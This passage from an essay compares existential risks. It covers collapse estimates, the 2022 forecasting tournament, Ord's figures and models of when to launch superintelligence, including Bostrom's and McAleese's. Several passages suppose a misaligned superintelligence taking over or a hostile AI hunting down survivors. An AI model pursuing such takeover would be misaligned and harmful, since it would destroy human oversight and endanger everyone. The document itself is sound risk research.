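| Large nuclear war | 14% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Eruption, solar storm or crop failure | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Slow decline with no sudden cause | | | 1.0% |

The total risk of collapse is 7.8%. AI and epidemics account for 3.5 percentage points of that, and other causes account for the remaining 4.3. The 4.3% figure is the right one for ranking collapse beside the other problems, because the full 7.8% would count some of the risk from AI and epidemics twice. Adding 4.3% to the 10% for AI and the 6% for epidemics gives a combined risk of 20.3%, or slightly less because more than one of these events could happen in the same fifty years.

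The remaining chance, 4.3% over fifty years, is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.09% a year. That gives a median wait of nearly 800 years, far later than for the other three problems. As with epidemics, though, the most likely single year is the next one, because a nuclear war needs no new technology.

Collapses are harder to divide among causes when two causes combine. If an epidemic brings down governments only because a crop failure has already weakened them, preventing either would have prevented the collapse. Each could reasonably be blamed for all of it, and the shares would then add up to 200%. Assigning each collapse to its first cause avoids the double counting, but this choice is partly arbitrary because a crop failure may come first and still matter less than the epidemic.

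For that reason, the remainder suits a list of risks but understates the value of work that makes societies more resilient. Suppose that food reserves, together with plans for growing food without much sunlight, halved the chance that an epidemic, a nuclear war or a natural disaster led to collapse. By the table's figures, that would remove 2.4 percentage points of risk. The remainder includes only 1.65 of those points. The other 0.75 comes from collapses that the list counts under disease.

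## How do forecasters compare the dangers over different horizons?

The collapse probabilities calculated above combined historical rates with invented figures. A few forecasting exercises have instead asked the same people about several dangers, using the same definition of disaster for each. The answers are only opinions, but they concern comparable events, and some cover more than one period.

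### Ord's list for the century

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best known. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the century after 2020 at 1 in 6. Unaligned AI was the largest part, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, unforeseen dangers 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, whose estimates differ by a factor of three, but not the order of AI and nuclear war, whose estimates differ by a factor of 100.

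An estimate of risk over a whole century depends partly on when the danger is expected to arrive. In 2020 Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI within the century at about 10%. He also thought AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost everything in that time, which implies a one in five chance of catastrophe if it did. His 2026 forecast gives transformative AI about a 90% chance within a hundred years. If he still expected one in five such arrivals to end in catastrophe, his figure for AI would now be about 18%. This calculation relies on the one in five implied by his 2020 views, which he may have since revised. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described developments in both directions for pandemics and AI, and gave no new figures.

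### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters earned that label in earlier contests, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within two years. The experts studied AI, disease, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. They were not a representative sample of their fields. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

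Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, first of only experts or only superforecasters, and later of both. Each team had to give the strongest argument for its median forecast and plausible arguments for higher and lower ones. In the last stage, participants read another team's reasoning before making their final forecasts.

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward the accurate forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly guessing what the others will predict. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

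The institute was concerned that participants who discussed how a disease could kill a tenth of humanity might write down something dangerous. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the institute therefore asked about the worst biological catastrophes only in surveys before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons. The published answers cover 2100 but not 2030 or 2050.

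The table gives the median final forecasts. It adds Ord's estimates and a Metaculus figure for AI from July 2023.

| Outcome | Danger | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | AI | Metaculus | | | 15% |
| | Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
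| | Engineered disease | Superforecasters | | | 0.8% |
| | Engineered disease | Biorisk experts | | | 3% |
| | Natural disease | Superforecasters | | | 1% |
| | Natural disease | Biorisk experts | | | 0.85% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
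| | Engineered disease | Superforecasters | | | 0.01% |
| | Engineered disease | Biorisk experts | | | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | AI | Ord | | | 10%, by 2120 |
| | Engineered disease | Ord | | | 3.3%, by 2120 |
| | Nuclear war | Ord | | | 0.1%, by 2120 |

Across all causes, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median expert gave 20% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

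### Where the order changes

Superforecasters think nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity at every date, but the ratio falls from fifty to one by 2030 to less than two to one by 2100. They also think nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI is three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

Dividing the risk added in each period by the number of years makes the timing clearer. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' figures imply a yearly risk from nuclear war of about 0.06% until 2030, 0.07% from then to 2050 and 0.04% afterwards. This is roughly constant, as a state risk should be. Their yearly risk from AI is about 0.001% until 2030, then 0.036%, then 0.028%. The AI experts' figures are much higher, at 0.04%, 0.23% and 0.14%, but also rise steeply after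 2030 and then decline somewhat. The groups therefore disagreed far more about how dangerous AI would be than about when the danger would be greatest. Both put most of the danger after 2030. Many forecasters now expect AI to match top experts or transform the world at about that time or earlier, so the figures for 2030 most need revision.

The threshold changes the order because some kinds of catastrophe are more likely than others to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests that about one in six AI catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with about one in fifty nuclear wars on that scale and one in eighty engineered epidemics. These ratios are rough, since the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of individual forecasters' ratios. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* offers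 the sensible explanation that a hostile AI might deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas people in bunkers and on remote islands would outlive most wars and diseases. Participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that it would have little reason to pursue everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that a hostile AI would no more pursue remote villagers than it would exterminate raccoons.

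The ranking of natural and engineered disease also depends on the death toll. Superforecasters thought natural disease slightly more likely than engineered disease to kill a tenth of humanity, but engineered disease more than five times as likely to cause extinction. The biorisk experts thought engineered disease a hundred times as likely as natural disease to cause extinction. The institute also asked about diseases that kill 1% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance at 4% for engineered disease and 3.6% for natural disease, while experts put it at about 10% and 8%.

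The choice of forecaster matters as much as the threshold. Specialists judging the danger in their own field put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% for AI, 1% for engineered disease and 0.55% for nuclear war, the same ranking as Ord's. Superforecasters put nuclear war second and engineered disease a distant third. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so a few different respondents could have moved disease to third in the specialists' ranking too.

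### Natural rates and missing weapons

In their discussions of disease, most teams started with the historical rate of epidemics that killed 1% of humanity. They usually put this at about 0.3% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of such an epidemic by 2100. Their medians for natural disease were far lower because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep improving. They made a similar reduction for epidemics that kill a tenth of humanity. The rough historical rate of one to three of these in 2,000 years implies a chance of about 4% to 11% by 2100, but both groups gave 1% or less.

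The forecasts for deliberate attack are harder to explain. Williams reports that experts expected about 3.4 biological attacks by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, and superforecasters expected about two. For attacks that kill at least 100,000, the experts' median was zero, yet the experts who studied biorisk gave engineered disease a 3% chance of killing 800 million people by 2100. Perhaps they expected almost all of the danger to come after 2050, or to come from accidents. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a disease, or may not have considered their answers together. If the last explanation is right, the 3% estimate deserves less weight than the experts' knowledge of the subject would suggest.

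Superforecasters' extinction figures have a similar gap. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, both kinds of disease and other natural events add up to about 0.47% by 2100, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from all causes. Medians need not add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that they attributed much of the risk to unlisted dangers, as Ord did.

### Why so few changed their minds

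Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups' forecasts. The gap widened for extinction from engineered disease, as the superforecasters' median fell about tenfold between the two surveys and the experts' rose slightly. However, half of the biorisk experts had dropped out by the second survey.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that participants sought evidence to confirm their views, and that this was easier on questions where they would never be shown to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

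Some participants blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters told him that AI progress was probably hype, as it had been before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others found it slow and tiring to argue through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and about half of the experts left before the end.

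Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement about its danger. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so even on that assumption they thought extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

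The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. There the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how quickly AI could do serious harm, although the wider set of outcomes must also explain some of the convergence.

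The wording of a question can matter more than its horizon. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a millionth as large as those of people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. Nobody has measured how much smaller, and it would have to be much smaller for the second decimal place of 2.13% to be meaningful.

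The order in which forecasters rank the dangers is probably more reliable than the figures they give. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear war, so the groups differ partly in their general tendency to expect disaster, which raises or lowers all their estimates together. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 more researchers, even though superforecasters considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe.

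### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and the results on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

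The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other technologies, so it is not a strong reason to trust their warnings more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the real amount was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in all of these cases, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

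Accuracy on these short-range questions was also almost unrelated to how worried forecasters were about extinction. Individual forecasters did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the present trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would also do well at forecasting existential catastrophe, except in the year one occurred.

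One-year forecasts have been more accurate. In the survey of 2025 benchmarks that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a test of hacking ability, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

### Later figures and other rankings

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most of them kept their forecasts. Forecasts changed more on Metaculus, whose users can revise their answers at any time. Astral Codex Ten reports that the site's forecast of a global catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament, rose from 30% in summer 2022 to 38% in July 2023. Its forecast of one caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%, which accounts for the whole increase. If the superforecasters' estimate had risen in proportion,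 they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 5%, making AI a likelier cause than nuclear war. These figures are more than three years old, and Metaculus attracts many people who already worry about existential risk.

The World Economic Forum surveys a much larger and less specialised group. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated how severe the effects of 33 risks would be over two years and over ten. Conflict between states over trade and investment came first in the two-year ranking, followed by misinformation. Extreme weather and the loss of ecosystems ranked highest over ten years. Harm from AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

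That jump resembles the one in the tournament, where AI mattered little before 2030 and a great deal afterwards. But the forum's respondents rated severity on a scale from 1 to 7, so their answers can't be converted into probabilities. Their threshold is also far lower, because an event counts if it would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. A recession could do that without killing anyone. The report is therefore better evidence of what leaders worry about than of which danger could end civilisation.

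Genetic enhancement is missing from nearly all of these lists. The forum's closest entry is a broad category for new technologies that includes biotechnology. One reason for the omission is that the other exercises count deaths or the loss of humanity's future, and enhancement is unlikely to cause either directly. Its expected effects also include large benefits, which lists of dangers leave out. There is no sudden event to forecast, and the first strongly enhanced adults are unlikely before about 2060, so enhancement would score close to zero by 2030 or 2050 on any of these scales. Its absence results from how the questions are framed and isn't evidence that its impact will be small. Collapse is mostly missing too, except as part of the deaths from other causes.

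### How good are the methods?

The methods behind these exercises differ greatly in quality, even though the numbers they produce look alike. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 66 sources and informally rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. They did most of this work before the tournament. The table applies two of their ratings to the exercises described here.

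| Exercise | Closest method in the review | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's list | One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low |
| World Economic Forum | Averaged survey of opinion | Medium | Low |
| Metaculus | Prediction market | Medium | Low |
| 2022 tournament | Structured questioning with discussion | Medium to high | Medium |

Ord does better than the typical individual in his category because he explains his reasoning at length and gives a margin of error. Metaculus users compete for points, but those who correctly predict extinction can never receive any. The tournament comes closest to following Beard and colleagues' recommendation to have experts justify their answers, discuss their differences and then answer again.

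Researchers can estimate some dangers more objectively, using astronomical models for asteroid strikes and, in part, past frequencies for pandemics or volcanic eruptions. But estimates that use historical data can still disagree. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The reviewers thought more highly of Bayesian networks, which map how each possible failure changes the probability of the others and can take in new evidence. They found nobody who had used one to estimate existential risk.

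For AI, every source they reviewed relied at least partly on opinion. A ranking that places AI beside asteroids or natural disease therefore compares a judgement about something new with estimates based on at least some relevant history. Careful discussion can improve the judgement about AI, but there is still no comparable history to base it on.

### The record over decades

Few people have tested forecasts over the periods that matter here. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped design the tournament, reported on two decades of political and economic forecasts by 284 experts. The average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation, and accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Superforecasters have a much better record, but Beard and colleagues note that they do significantly worse on questions more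 than twelve months ahead. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because results arrive slowly and nobody knows which early events would be good substitutes.

Longer forecasts have not always failed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where the specialists had no initial advantage.

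Forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting those questions right because they concerned things that change slowly. A country usually takes many years to build a nuclear weapon, and outsiders can often see it trying. Populations decline and enhanced children grow up at least as slowly, so forecasts of these changes may be reasonably good even decades ahead, once the technology and the laws are known. AI is much harder to forecast, as the tournament's three-year forecasts have already shown. The tournament's next large group of questions closes in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists.

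## How does each problem change the timing of the others?

Forecasters usually give each danger its own date or probability, but the dates depend on one another. An AI that sped up biology would let someone make a mirror bacterium sooner. A nuclear war that destroyed the few factories able to make the most advanced chips could set AI back by decades.

### If AI comes first

Most forecasts put transformative AI ahead of the other marker events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could then compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

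Their argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI researchers the world could run grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability costs about a tenth as much each year as the year before, and companies have about two and a half times as much computing power to run it on. This adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of it. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

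They calculate that making a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold. This figure allows for discoveries getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI does not speed up its own development, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

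Research also needs experiments, which take time and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that effort must grow ten times as much as their model implies, but the tenfold margin is a guess. They add that overall progress could be very fast even if some fields made none. That is true of the average, but it does not help date biological dangers or genetic enhancement, because new mathematics does not make cells divide faster or children grow up sooner.

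The table shows how much difference this makes if transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, and laboratory research then goes three or ten times as fast. The dates at the present pace are late but plausible.

| Event | Present pace | Three times as fast from 2038 | Ten times as fast from 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could make a mirror bacterium | 2050 | 2042 | 2039 |
| Repeated embryo selection is ready | 2055 | 2044 | 2040 |
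| Its first children reach working age | 2079 | 2068 | 2064 |

AI brings the biological danger forward to within a few years of AI's arrival. It also brings forward the arrival of genetically enhanced adults, but they still come at least 25 years after AI, because faster research shortens only the years before the children are born.

AI could also make a collapse more likely. If one nuclear power were about to build an effective missile defence, its rivals might strike before they lost the ability to retaliate. A leading country might go to war to stop another from overtaking it. Robot-built factories could produce far larger arsenals. People would also have less time to decide what to do in a crisis. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise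 significantly for many years, though AI could also help produce better vaccines and ways to verify treaties.

### What can people leave to aligned AI?

One reply is that none of this calls for preparation now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some work. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, will have little effect on later medicine if AI soon takes over the search.

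Some researchers reject leaving challenges to later, more capable AI when those challenges arise before AI can deal with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later, more capable AI could not restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

The reasoning also fails when a chance to act ends early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share its benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make that agreement.

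Finally, some preparation takes years no matter how capable AI becomes, because governments have to negotiate treaties, people have to learn new skills, and politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years. The table shows how all three tests apply to the other problems in the ranking.

| Problem | Does it arise before aligned AI can help? | Chance that may close early | Delay that AI can't remove | Work that can probably wait |
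|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological catastrophe | Yes | Banning mirror life while nobody is trying to make it | Equipping buildings and filling stockpiles | Designing drugs for diseases that don't yet exist |
| Genetic enhancement | Probably not | Setting rules before a large industry exists | Children growing up | Finding the relevant genes |
| Collapse | Nuclear war could, slow decline probably not | Agreeing limits on weapons before AI upsets the balance of power | Building food reserves and trust between governments | Replacing scarce materials, adapting to low birth rates |

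Biological defence most deserves attention now, because it takes years to prepare and biological risk could grow well before any AI can contain it.

Enhancement takes the longest to have an effect, but as Benson-Tilsen accepts, that is a reason to start now only if AI arrives late. The laws on who may use the technology are a better candidate for early work, because the first laws passed often stay in place.

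How AI affects the risk of collapse depends on the cause. A nuclear war could happen before any AI can help prevent it. The resource shortages modelled in World3 and the effects of low birth rates develop over decades, and a civilisation with aligned superintelligence could probably deal with them easily.

### How long should people wait before launching superintelligence?

If people could choose when to launch the first superintelligence, waiting would give alignment researchers more time but leave humanity exposed to every danger that an aligned superintelligence might remove. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that reduces the choice to this trade-off.

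Let *h* be the background risk of an existential catastrophe per year, and let P(*t*) be the risk that a launch in year *t* causes one. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself. The chance of doing both is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − P(*t*)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

−P′(*t*)/(1 − P(*t*)) = *h*.

The left side is the yearly increase in the chance of a successful launch, as a fraction of that chance. People should wait while this is greater than *h* and launch when it falls to *h*. The model assumes that a successful launch permanently ends the background risk, which would also end the time of perils.

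Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and alignment research reduces this risk by about 5% of its current value each year, so that P(*t*) = 0.5e^(−0.05*t*). Then −P′ = 0.05P, and the rule becomes P = *h*/(*h* + 0.05). With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 2%, after about 65 years. With a background risk of 1% a year, they should launch when it has fallen to nearly 17%, after about 22 years. The table repeats this for other rates of progress.

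| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait if *h* = 0.1% | Best wait if *h* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 years, launching at 9% risk | None, launching at 50% risk |
| 5% | 65 years, at 2% | 22 years, at 17% |
| 10% | 39 years, at 1% | 17 years, at 9% |

Slow progress in alignment can justify a very long wait if the world is otherwise safe, but no wait at all if the background risk is high, because waiting then loses as much as it gains.

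Misjudging the background risk lowers the chance of success. If the risk is 1% a year and people wait 65 years, their chance is about 51%, barely better than if they had launched at once and below the 67% they could have had. If the risk is 0.1% a year and they launch after 22 years, their chance is 82% instead of a possible 92%.

The model also shows why governments might launch too soon. A government that expects to lose a war might put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year even if the risk to humanity is only 0.1%. It would then launch once the launch risk fell to 17%, although waiting until 2% would be better for everyone else. Better alignment methods could make things worse here, because cutting the launch risk from 25% to 15% might lead such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

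McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Ord's figures to compare the benefit of delaying AI with the risk from other dangers during the delay. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, volcanoes, natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003% of existential risk a year, some 300 times less. If these were the only other dangers, people should delay AI for as long as alignment research kept helping.

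Engineered diseases and other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% over the century, not much below the 10% he gave AI. McAleese concludes that if these dangers were larger than the danger from AI, or growing, getting AI sooner might reduce the total risk. But 8% a century, spread evenly, is less than 0.1% a year, still far below the one percentage point a year gained from alignment research. By these figures, the best choice in the model above is to wait the full fifty years until the launch risk reaches zero.

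The one-point guess is weak because McAleese supports it only by noting that it would mean solving alignment in about fifty years. Even so, waiting would be worthwhile at the start unless progress were more than twenty times slower. The case for some delay is therefore fairly strong if existential risk is all that counts and people really can delay.

### The best date for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom reaches a very different answer because he looks for the date that would give people alive today the longest and best lives, and leaves out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

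His simplest comparison is between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

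which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while alignment improves. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (2.5%), *m*₁ is the chance after a successful launch (0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk falling at 5% a year, people should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. The existential-risk model gave 65 years. The main difference is that waiting costs each person a 2.5% yearly chance of death, while it costs humanity perhaps a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction.

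These are some of Bostrom's best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk if launched now | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, but other assumptions can make them much longer. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero.

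A more detailed version separates the years before anyone can build such an AI from a pause between building it and using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, the AI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the AI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly later. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build the AI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's general advice is to develop the AI quickly and then introduce it slowly.

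*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a related reason to do some safety research late. In its model, knowledge can lose value as AI advances. If knowledge keeps half its value through each unit of progress, it keeps only an eighth after three units. But research done late can't prevent accidents with earlier systems, so the best timing depends on how fast knowledge loses value and how much more productive researchers become with better AI models.

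Events elsewhere in the ranking also affect when Bostrom thinks superintelligence should be launched. If AI just short of superintelligence spread biological weapons, more people would die during a pause, so the best pause would be shorter. An effective treatment for ageing would make the best pause longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in fifty years, since most of them would still be alive. A good chance of developing such a treatment without superintelligence would undermine much of the case for hurrying, but he does not estimate that chance.

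### Objections to Bostrom's answer

The most important objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is alarmed by the paper, raises this objection and adds that Bostrom also ignores much of what living people want, since many care what happens to humanity after they die (*Full speed ahead!*). Häggström thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone takes such a risk.

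Bostrom replied to similar criticism on a forum, saying that working out what follows from one moral view is normal in philosophy and that he had written other papers about future generations. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. That may be accurate, but it does not show that governments are right. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

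The model gives odd results even for people now alive. Bostrom allows *x* to represent the share of people the launch is expected to kill. Under the formula, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then be justified if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide when a few people gain many years of life and most people die.

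His constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die within ten years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 8% would, because most people now alive are not yet old. Correcting this would lengthen many of the recommended waits, though probably not to the 65 years that the existential-risk model gave.

The two models differ mainly in whose future they count, and better forecasts won't settle that. In both models, a pause could be worthwhile if the risk is substantial and alignment research is making progress, and the time just before a powerful system goes into wide use is valuable.

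### If a pandemic or collapse comes first

A great epidemic or a collapse could also come before transformative AI. The illustrative rates used earlier for epidemics, and for collapses not caused by AI or disease, together give about a 2.5% chance of at least one in the next twelve years and about 19% in the next hundred. This possibility therefore matters mainly if AI takes much longer than most forecasters expect.

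Some disasters would not delay AI. COVID-19 did not visibly slow it, and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 during the first wave. An epidemic forty times as deadly would close factories and interrupt trade, but companies might respond by automating more work. A worldwide collapse would delay AI, because data centres can't run without electricity and chipmaking depends on suppliers in many countries. If 90% of people died, recovery might take a century or two.

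Such a delay is much less useful than the one in the model, where the launch risk falls because researchers spend the time on alignment, whereas survivors would spend it growing food. Fifty lost years at a background risk of 0.1% a year would reduce humanity's chance of survival by nearly 5% and leave the launch risk unchanged. The launch risk might even rise if the people who understood alignment died or the institutions that test AI systems and enforce agreements disappeared.

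People might also be more careless on the second attempt. McAleese argues that war or a severely damaged climate could raise the risk from AI even if neither threatened extinction itself. Hostile countries would find it harder to agree on limits, and people in a poor and damaged world might be "desperate to try anything" that promised relief. Some computers and published methods would survive, so builders could move faster than the first time, but people would have to rebuild safety institutions from the start.

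Survivors might instead be more cautious, particularly if technology had caused the disaster. Both reactions have precedents. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons after the gas attacks of the First World War, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Rivalry seems to have mattered more than the memory of disaster, so McAleese's worry is plausible for any collapse that leaves several competing states. If no large states survived, people might have longer to learn caution, although they would also have to relearn many other things.

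### If enhancement comes first

Genetic enhancement could arrive before AI only if AI is late or governments delay it. McAleese thinks this order might be safer and sees that as a reason to delay AI. Like Benson-Tilsen, McAleese expects highly able people to help alignment more than AI development, because engineers can build AI by trial and error. Enhanced people might also be more likely to take the danger seriously.

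The delay model shows when enhanced researchers would make a large difference. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, the launch risk starts at 50%, and these researchers begin to contribute in year 40.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best chance of success without enhancement | With enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, rising to 10% in year 40 | 92% | 93% |
| 1%, rising to 5% in year 40 | 77% | 89% |

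If ordinary researchers are making good progress, enhanced researchers will have little left to do when they arrive. They add 12 percentage points if alignment is very hard for unenhanced people, as Benson-Tilsen believes. But both rows assume that the world can hold back superintelligence for at least 59 years and that enhanced people don't help someone break the ban.

### Can anyone choose the order?

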